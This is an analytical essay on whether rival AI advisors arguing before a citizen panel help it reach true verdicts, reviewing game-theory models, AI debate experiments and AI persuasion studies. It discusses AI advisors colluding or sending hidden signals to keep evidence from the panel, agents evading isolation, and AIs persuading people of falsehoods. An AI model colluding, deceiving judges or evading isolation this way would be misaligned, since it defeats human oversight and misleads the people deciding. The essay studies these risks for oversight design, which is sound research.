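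If one unit in the model is 1,000 pounds of damages, a claimant who testifies alone overstates her loss by exactly 1,000 pounds. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 1,000 and awards the true amount. She gains nothing by exaggerating, but she has to do it anyway, because the arbiter would subtract 1,000 from an honest figure too. When both parties testify, the arbiter averages their figures. Each figure counts for half as much, so the claimant overstates the loss by only 500 pounds, the defendant understates it by 500, and the average is exactly right. Total spending on exaggeration also halves, although two parties now pay the fixed cost of appearing.

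A panel could do well here by taking the midpoint between the two sides' claims, even without understanding the game. But this relies on exaggeration costing both sides the same. If the agency can produce a convincing distortion more cheaply, the midpoint moves in its favour. AI may also make distortion cheaper for everyone. In this model, if it became ten times cheaper, each side would exaggerate ten times as much. An arbiter who knew the exact cost could still correct for the exaggeration, but fifteen citizens who had never seen such advisors probably couldn't.

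The order of speaking matters too. Emons and Fluet find that if the parties testify one after the other, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, because the first knows that an exaggeration will provoke one from the second. A companion paper, *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet 2009), lets the parties decide whether to testify at all. At most one does, and neither does when the true amount is close to what the arbiter already expects. An arbiter who cares a great deal about accuracy does better to summon the parties. For the benefits panel, that would mean having the power to make an advisor answer.

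The two sides can also have all the facts and still disagree about what they mean, as with the agency's claim that its software is fair. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that hears each side's explanation of the same evidence and picks the one more likely to have produced it. If the court ranks explanations perfectly, any exaggeration loses to a slightly more plausible explanation, so both sides offer the most plausible one.

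Because courts make mistakes, an advocate may gain by telling an unlikely story that would bring a large reward if the court accepted it. In the formula that Froeb and colleagues use, a single number measures how well the court can tell good explanations from bad. When the number is 3, an explanation twice as likely as its rival wins eight times in nine. When it is 1, the better explanation wins two times in three, and when it is zero, each wins half the time. Both sides exaggerate, but one side exaggerates more if doing so makes its story less implausible than it would make the other side's. On average, the court's decisions then favor the side with the more extreme and less likely story. This bias shrinks as the evidence grows or the court gets better at judging. Competition between advocates therefore helps most when the judge is already good at telling which explanation is better, which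 a lay panel may not be in a technical dispute.

### Cross-examination

A rival advisor can question its opponent as well as present evidence of its own. The American legal scholar Wigmore called cross-examination the greatest engine ever invented for discovering the truth, but he also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model both effects in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*. A party finds one or two pieces of evidence and may show only the favourable one. The opponent then asks questions to suggest that the party is hiding something. The questions only partly reveal whether it is, so an honest witness sometimes fails the test.

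Suppose the claimants' advisor shows the panel a favourable audit in each of 100 hearings. In 70, the advisor has shown everything it found, and the claimants are right. In the other 30, it is hiding a second document that proves them wrong. Without cross-examination, the panel rules for the claimants every time and is wrong in 30 hearings.

The agency's advisor now asks questions. It wants as many opponents as possible to fail, whether honest or dishonest, as long as a failure is still convincing enough to change the verdict. Suppose 25 of the 30 dishonest opponents fail, along with 25 of the 70 honest ones. A panel that sees a failure now thinks it just as likely as not that the opponent was hiding something, which is barely enough to find for the agency. The panel still makes 30 mistakes, over the 5 dishonest opponents who passed and the 25 honest ones who failed, but most of them now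 favor the agency. Fluet and Lanzi prove that this holds generally in their model, for any given amount of evidence.

The effect on the search for evidence is worse. The claimants' side now wins less often with the evidence it has, so it has less reason to search. The agency's side can win by asking questions, so it also has less reason to search. The panel ends up less informed than if nobody had asked questions.

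Re-examination helps by letting the claimants' advisor, after cross-examination, ask its own witness the questions its opponent avoided or, in a hearing between AI systems, explain the answers that looked bad. If this allows 15 of the 25 honest advisors who failed to pass, along with 5 of the 25 dishonest ones, the panel now makes 10 mistakes of each kind, 20 in total. Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination followed by re-examination extracts information from the party as well as any examination could under the same limits. The reduced incentive to search remains, so the overall effect can still be positive or negative. They add that questioning by the court can replace re-examination. An AI debate that ended with one advisor's hostile questions and gave the other no chance to reply would be the worst of these arrangements.

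### Advisors that work together

All of this assumes that the two advisors want different things. If they collude to keep something from the panel, the panel is in the same position as with a single advocate, but doesn't know it.

Rival AI advisors have little reason to collude within one hearing, since only one can win. But they may share an interest unrelated to the verdict. If both would like AI to have a larger role in the agency, neither will bring up evidence against it, just as neither brought up the missed overpayments. Two systems that meet in hundreds of hearings could also leave each other's worst arguments unchallenged and take turns winning.

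Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent this among question-answering systems, even very capable ones that nobody trusts individually. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument from his 2019 report, sets out six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it. The rival advisors in the benefits case meet only some of the helpful ones:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Two advisors before the benefits panel |
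|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Two |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | One honest advisor can ruin it |
| Similar systems with shared histories and goals | Different histories and conflicting goals | Conflicting roles, but perhaps the same model |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Open speech, which may carry hidden signals |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions with little to observe | One hearing for the panel, perhaps hundreds for the supplier |
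| Every system knows these facts | Systems lack this knowledge | Both probably know how hearings work |

Drexler's case rests on having many varied critics, since one can be enough to expose the rest. He adds that such arrangements are often good engineering anyway, because a fixed model with no memory of earlier cases treats each question as a one-off. Organisers of a hearing could copy some of this by using several critics from different suppliers and giving them no record of past hearings. Keeping the critics apart may be harder than it sounds, since in 2026 AI agents found ways to communicate although their developers had meant to isolate them.

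Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than their designers would notice that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so that the designers hadn't thought of. Drexler answers that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. This answer defends large, varied groups of systems much better than it defends debate. Some people who accept his argument still expect two debaters with no other constraints to end up colluding as they become more capable. Two copies of one model may not even need to communicate, because each can reason that the other will think as it does.

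How much this matters depends on how capable the advisors are. There is little reason to expect it from systems that can barely follow the dispute, and the objection is mostly about systems far beyond human ability. But neither side of the disagreement has proof.

### The same blind spots

Two copies of one model can also fail the panel without colluding. If the model has learned from its training data that dividing yearly pay by twelve is a normal way to find monthly earnings, the claimants' advisor will see nothing wrong with the software's method and will spend the hearing on typing errors and late letters. It is already trying as hard as it can to win, so rewarding it more for finding flaws would not help, and neither would forbidding it to talk to its opponent.

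Milgrom and Roberts's result relies on at least one party knowing the fact that would correct the panel, so it doesn't help when they all miss it. If each advisor has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, both miss it 20% of the time, and the panel is no better off than with one advisor.

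The obvious remedy is to use models from different developers, but unlike copies of one model, they aren't guaranteed to be equally strong. They may also share blind spots if they were trained on much of the same text.

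## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Since 2022, researchers have held debates in front of human judges and measured how often the judges picked the right side. Debate usually improved their accuracy. In the studies that found a benefit, accuracy after the debate ranged from 58% to 88%, and it was highest where the judges saw quotations they could trust.

### Stories the judge can't read

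In the first experiments, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a two-turn sequel, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people a difficult question about a story, two possible answers, arguments for each, and 90 seconds to look at the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests some reasons for the result. Judges who have skimmed a story may pay little attention to the arguments, and debaters who face at most one reply run little risk of being caught in a lie.

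In that later study, researchers at New York University hid the story from the judge. The stories were science fiction, about 5,000 words long, so nobody could answer questions about them from general knowledge. Nineteen people, twelve of them from the university's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could insert short quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could ask questions. The judge decided when to stop, and lost a few points for every extra round.

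Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person argued for an answer that was right half the time. If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 times in 100. The researchers estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that perfect judging would reach about 92.5%, since a few questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

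Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to consultancy's 4, and debaters quoted 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for consultants. The researchers' explanation is that judges have little reason to believe a consultant's claim without a quotation, whereas a claim that an informed opponent can't refute gains some credibility. The scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities and penalized extra rounds, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by answering "50%" at the start and ending the session.

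Each procedure produced about two dozen wrong verdicts, and the researchers looked for the causes of each. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts, and the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38%. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. A hearing could easily prevent that mistake by requiring one more round after the opening statements, and another whenever the panel's opinion changes.

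When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated. It also argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges who faced a GPT-4 consultant were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

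With stronger AI debaters, debate regained its advantage over consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories, with GPT-4-Turbo on both sides. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debate lasted three rounds and 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. In earlier research, readers who had the full text scored 89% on a similar but slightly harder set of questions, so the debates closed most of the gap between people without the text and people with it.

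### Judges who already have a view

In the story experiments, almost every judge began close to 50% because they had no opinions about a story they hadn't read, but a citizen on the benefits panel may have strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose COVID-19 as their topic. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether claims from a pool of 121 were true or false. Two copies of GPT-4o, both supplied with reference sources, argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The study ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

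Judges' general beliefs were a poor predictor of how accurately they judged specific claims. For example, someone who firmly believes in masks might reject one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Before the debates, the mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and the sceptics 62%.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and each belief group gained about seven points. Consultancy left average accuracy almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%, but mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9% while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. The 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges reported in the study's abstract is the final gap between debate and consultancy, and about half of it exists because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics could easily be chance, as could the difference between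 the two belief groups once the analysis allowed for the same people judging several claims. Human judges saw only claims about COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues also ran debates on climate claims, but with AI judges.

In their consultancy sessions, judges reached the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was defending the truth and 37% of the time when it wasn't. Debate's 70% is far better than the average of the two, but consultants in these experiments are wrong half the time, which few real advisors are. On these figures, a lone advisor that is right more than about 70% of the time would lead judges to the right answer more often than a debate between two.

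Suppose the benefits agency is right in nine hearings out of ten. A panel that hears only the agency's advisor would reach the right verdict about 79% of the time, and adding a claimants' advisor would lower that to 70%. But in the tenth hearing, where the software has gone wrong, the panel with one advisor would find for the claimants only 37% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad measure of a procedure meant to catch an institution's mistakes. The calculation also assumes that judges would treat a usually reliable advisor just as they treated one that was wrong half the time. They would probably trust it more, and so catch even fewer of the agency's mistakes.

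Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). But neither procedure led judges to estimate their own accuracy well. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who said "70%" after every debate would have scored about 0.21, better than the judges' own estimates.

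### Debates with nothing to look up

In all these experiments, the debaters had documents that the judge didn't. Carro and colleagues removed this advantage by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue from general knowledge about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. The human judges were 507 non-experts recruited online, who each saw only one session. They first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers balanced the sample so that roughly half the judges in each condition believed the false statement.

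Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read three short rounds of argument, and chose again. In the supersonic example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable.

Of the 92 judges who read a debate and answered the same question again, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. The improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the 80 judges who had a consultant, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest increase in any single-judge condition.

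Debate therefore corrected far more people than it misled, but the judges may still have been guessing after reading a debate. With 92 judges, their final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 47% and 67%. They had started below 50%, partly because the researchers wrote plausible false statements and recruited people likely to believe them. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher than the debate group. The final gap between the two groups was nine points, and a simple test suggests that a gap this large between groups this small would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

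Judges who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so they were still wrong more often than right. Those who began with the true belief improved from 62% to 70%. Confidence was a limited guide to who was right. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were wrong a quarter of the time.

Another condition came closer to testing understanding. Carro and colleagues showed 89 judges a debate on one question, then asked them a different question about the same subject. For example, a judge who had read about American policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on their original question before the debate, a difference that was not significant. The researchers infer that the benefit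 carries over to related questions, because judges who answered the question they had read about did about as well, at 57.6%. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so a large loss is also possible.

Even a clear result would have shown only shallow understanding. To answer the second question, a judge needs to learn only one fact, that supersonic airliners existed. The equivalent for the benefits panel would be to learn that the software has made mistakes and then guess that it made another.

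### Counting votes and talking it over

The benefits panel has fifteen members, but nearly all debate experiments use one judge at a time. Carro and colleagues tried three ways of combining the judgments of several people. For voting, they took judges who had separately read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and counted the majority. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When they gave more weight to more confident judges, the figures were 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). The latter is the highest accuracy in the study, but weighting added only two correct groups out of 72, the same advantage it had before the debate.

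Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, 127 judges read a debate and then chatted online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who kept the conversation going. They were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one assigned to each answer, without being told what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance.

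The voting figures count groups and the discussion figures count individuals, so the two aren't directly comparable. Typing to strangers for ten minutes is also a weak version of the discussion that juries and citizen panels have. These results therefore don't show that panels should vote without talking.

As with the misreadings of Dana's file, a majority vote cancels out independent errors. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of fifteen about 79%. But if the judges are usually wrong, voting makes the result worse. Judges who began with the false general belief were right 44% of the time, and fifteen independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority only about a third of the time. In groups where most members had started with the false belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time after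 the debate, compared with 83% in the other groups. Voting helps such a group only after the debate has persuaded most of its members of the right answer.

### How much the numbers can support

The studies use different baselines, so their gains are hard to compare. For example, Khan and colleagues asked other people to answer without help, whereas Rahman and colleagues asked the same judges before and after the debate.

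| Study | Judges | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People with 90 seconds to read the story | Questions about short stories | Answers without a debate | No significant gain |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 19 debaters, students and researchers | Questions about a hidden story | Consultancy 74% | 84% |
| The same study, GPT-4 debaters | The same group | The same | Consultancy 80% | 78% |
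| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | Questions about a hidden story | No help 60%, consultancy 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, half mainstream and half sceptical | True-or-false claims about COVID-19 | Before debate 63.2%, after consultancy 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 92 non-experts (80 for consultancy) | Pairs of statements about science | Before debate 41.3%, after consultancy 48.8% | 57.6% |
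| The same study, related question | 89 non-experts | A new question on the same subject | Before debate 50.6% | 58.4%, not significant |
| The same study, confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | As for single judges | Before debate 45.8% | 65.3% |
| The same study, discussion | 127 non-experts | As for single judges | After debate 63.0% | 62.2% after discussion |

Judges' accuracy falls as the evidence gets harder to check. It is 78% to 88% where judges saw quotations that software had verified, 70% where debaters cited sources, and 58% where debaters only made assertions. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, the true side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never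 heard of Concorde could not check either claim. The pattern fits Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which competition between advocates works because nobody can fake the evidence. But the studies also differ in their judges, models and questions, and any of these could explain part of the drop. For Dana's hearing, the pattern is at least a reason to show the panel the payslips themselves.

Every judge also knew that exactly one of the two answers was right. This makes judging easier, because a judge who finds one side's case weak has reason to choose the other. In a public dispute, both sides may be wrong. For example, both advisors could misstate the total that the agency wrongly reclaimed.

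Researchers must know the correct answer in order to mark a verdict, which pushes them towards simple questions. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements, using specialist sources for the true ones, and no independent expert checked them. Some are debatable. They marked as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but a judge who doubts that anyone has printed a working kidney might reasonably choose the statement marked false. At New York University, 13% of the wrong debate verdicts involved a faulty question.

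The two sides were also about equally skilled. In the experiments with AI debaters, both debaters were copies of the same model, and at New York University they came from one small group of people. In the analysis of errors there, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was the honest debater's failure to use the available evidence. If skilled and equally matched debaters overlook evidence that often, a claimants' advisor that is cheaper than the agency's will probably overlook more.

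The judges had more training and practice than a panel of fifteen citizens chosen by lot, who would get one hearing and no feedback. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with each other and gave the best explanations. The New York judges learned the right answer after every session, so they could adjust how they judged, and the better half of them were right in at least 90% of debates. The judges also had little to read. Each debate in Carro and colleagues' study had at most 600 words, and a session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes.

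### AI systems as stand-in judges

An agency could save a lot of money by replacing the fifteen citizens with another AI model, and developers who train models through debate would need an AI judge anyway. Debate helps AI judges when it gives them information they lack. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories, AI judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate, which was 12 points below the human judges. Without hidden information, the results are mixed. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found no consistent gain over asking the judge directly. They also report that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a gain only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from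 wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate improved GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even so, all five commercial models that they tested without telling them what to believe ended above the human judges' 57.6%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o reached 78.5% after the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of the human judges, who reached 70.1%.

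Part of the difference comes from what each kind of judge already knows. A large model has probably seen the facts about Concorde in its training data, so it starts at around 85%, and a skilled argument for the false side can lower that more than debate can raise it. A person who has never thought about the subject has more to learn. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that models have had a lot of practice at answering questions and very little at judging arguments. Carro and colleagues told models to hold a false belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and some models may have been trying to reconcile these instructions rather than weighing the evidence. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone member with the right belief gave it up during discussion more often than a lone member with the wrong belief corrected it. The opposite happened in groups of different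 models, so an agency that did use AI judges would do better to buy them from more than one supplier.

### What a dispute about an institution adds

None of these experiments concerned a dispute about an institution. The closest is the one on COVID-19, where people already had real convictions about the subject. But even there the debaters didn't represent anyone, so judges had no reason to favour one over the other before either had spoken. In Dana's case, one advisor would speak for the agency, and the panel would know it. People who distrust the agency may dismiss whatever its advisor tells them, and people who resent benefit claimants may dismiss the other side's advisor.

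Both debaters in these experiments also always had the same material, whereas in Dana's case the agency holds the files. Researchers could easily test the effect of unequal access with the story questions by giving the honest debater only half the pages. The result would show whether a panel can cope with a poorly informed claimants' advisor, or whether, as Shin's model suggests, the rules have to compensate by placing the burden of proof on the agency.

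The kind of knowledge in dispute also differs. A single quotation can often settle a question about a story, but the claim that the benefits software overcharges seasonal workers is about a pattern across thousands of files. The New York researchers list this difficulty among their open problems. They point out that some knowledge comes from seeing many examples and may have no short explanation that a debater could give. They also expect that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. Whether equal error rates in every region make the software fair is partly a question of this kind, with no answer key.

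The largest gap in these studies is that they record which answer people chose and how sure they were but, apart from Carro and colleagues' related questions, don't test what people learned. An experiment could test learning as suggested for the benefits panel, by having judges predict the program's bills for new claimants. The right comparison would be a group that spent the same ten minutes reading a plain description of how the program works, rather than consultancy, because a debate can lead people to the correct verdict and still teach them less than a page of neutral explanation.

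## Does a true case have an advantage when the advocate is an AI?

The proposal depends on what researchers call a truth advantage, meaning that an advocate persuades more people when arguing for the true answer than for a false one. If an AI advisor could defend a false answer just as well, the benefits panel would gain little from hearing two advisors. Most studies of AI persuasion pair one AI with one person in conversation. They find a truth advantage under some conditions, mainly among people who already know the answer and so need that advantage least.

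### Quiz takers and persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the researchers had assigned. That answer was wrong about half the time.

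Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Part of each gap comes from people who would have chosen the same answer without persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a truthful persuader was usually arguing for the answer quiz takers would have chosen anyway.

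Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it didn't, compared with people who worked alone. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. By this measure, truth had no advantage. But a truthful persuader had fewer answers to change. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of truth, since people who were wrong on their own were often guessing and so were easier to persuade. In terms of odds, the two effects were almost equal. People working alone gave about 2.4 right answers for each wrong one, and Claude roughly doubled those odds when truthful and roughly halved them when deceptive.

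In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, deception had a larger advantage. From a baseline of 75.3%, the model raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for incorrect ones.

### People who already know the answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that help explain when truth has an advantage. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. Each then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes per question, with an AI instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

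In the first experiment, each participant's last conversation was about a question on which they had little confidence, and the AI always argued against their answer. GPT-4.5 persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference well within chance. Average accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

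The researchers later pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which an AI disagreed with the participant. The AI won 81% of them when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. In their statistical model, the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. Most of the difference comes from people who were both right and confident. The AI's estimated chance of talking someone out of a right answer falls from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures may not hold up, but the pattern makes sense because someone who knows why an answer is right can see what is wrong with an argument against it.

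Lay judges are rarely in that position. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. On the benefits panel, a member who has worked irregular shifts might reject the agency's averaging at once, while one who has always had a steady salary might find it reasonable.

The advantage also depended on the AI explaining its answer. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Among participants who never learned the right answers, those who disagreed with the message followed it 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. In full conversations, the corresponding figures were 81% and 48%.

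Some falsehoods are hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and an AI assigned to argue for day 5 gave up 54% of the time. Across the experiments, AIs abandoned a false answer in 8% of conversations and a true one in only one of 1,467. Excluding the conversations where the AI gave up reduced the pooled truth advantage to just below statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations, but that experiment left out the questions that were hardest to lie about.

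The fourth experiment also included human persuaders. They won 65% of final conversations when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, respectively. The truth advantage was about twice as large for people, though the samples were too small to show that the advantages differ. People did worst when arguing for a false answer they had rejected earlier. A human lawyer's discomfort with a bad case may therefore give a jury some protection that it would lose with an AI advocate.

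### Feedback and trust

People can learn to distrust a bad advisor, but in these experiments they did so only when told the right answers. Jones and colleagues made the AI always right or always wrong in the first four conversations, then measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth. They told participants the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment and half of the third, and gave no feedback in the rest.

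| Fifth question | Told the right answers? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

The last row shows that, without feedback, the AI was no less persuasive after four wrong answers in a row. It doesn't show that people prefer liars. In the third experiment, the AI argued for a wrong answer in every participant's fifth conversation, so the two groups differed only in their earlier conversations, and the ten-point gap between them could easily be chance.

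In the second experiment, participants rated the AI that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally often. In the first experiment, even after feedback, participants thought it about equally likely that the AI was mistaken or deceiving them, although it had been instructed to deceive them.

Liu and colleagues found that people learned somewhat over the ten quiz questions. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success in arguing for right answers barely changed. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less afterwards, but some of them may have been hard to persuade from the start.

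A panel that hears one dispute gets no feedback on the advisors' accuracy, and it may trust them highly from the start. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, compared with 50% for human persuaders. Organisers could publish each advisor's record in hearings that a later audit had settled. That would expose an advisor that was usually wrong, but it would make a usually reliable one more dangerous when it was wrong. After the AI had given four answers that were confirmed as correct, it talked 67% of people out of a correct answer they were confident about. If the agency's software is right in nine hearings out of ten, its advisor will have that kind of record in the hearing where the software is wrong.

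These participants had less reason to be wary than a panel would. Most were students with no money at stake, and their instructions described the AI only as "an advisor" that might be wrong, whereas the citizens on a panel would know that one advisor speaks for the agency.

### Persuasion by volume

Skilled human advocates don't seem to match AI in written conversation either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research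 time. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The debaters' results didn't improve significantly. In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

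The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 55. These limits also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds.

These conversations were about policy, so the study can't compare a true side with a false one. But the researchers checked individual claims and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot, so asking panel members whether they now understand the software would be a poor test of whether they do.

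When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but it wouldn't help Dana, because the panel votes the same day.

### Truth or the model's own opinion

An AI that argues better for true answers may do so because it would give those answers itself, rather than because they are true. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the true answer was also the one the AI would have given if asked neutrally, so the results fit both explanations.

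*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by members of the team behind the 2026 science debates, studied the effect of models' opinions in debates on questions with no agreed answer. Four models answered 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, five times each, and also answered reworded versions. The study kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated each other, taking three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

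Models won more often when they defended the view they had given beforehand. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better. When models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favor, based on a description of the judge, even if they had given the opposite view beforehand. This weakens Irving and colleagues' hope that, in training, agents who choose their own answers won't need to defend something they believe is false. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

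No human judged these debates. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may share many opinions with the debaters, so they may have won simply because it already agreed with them. But if the finding does carry over to people, it is bad for Dana, because a model that saw nothing wrong with the averaging would argue best for the agency, and the claimants' advisor would have to make the true case against its own opinion.

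### When a rival answers

We can't infer from a lone persuader's success rate what happens when an opponent can reply. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, a truthful Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer and a deceptive one roughly halved them. If the effects of their arguments simply added up, the two advisors would almost cancel out, and someone who heard both would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who heard neither.

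The effects of opposing arguments need not simply add together, though, because a good reply can make an opponent's claim worthless. There is some evidence for this. In the COVID-19 experiment in the previous section, two opposing advisors made judges more accurate, while a single one did not. Jones and colleagues note that in the study by Khan and colleagues, making a lone AI more persuasive weakened its truth advantage. But when two AIs argued against each other, more persuasive debaters led judges to the right answer more often.

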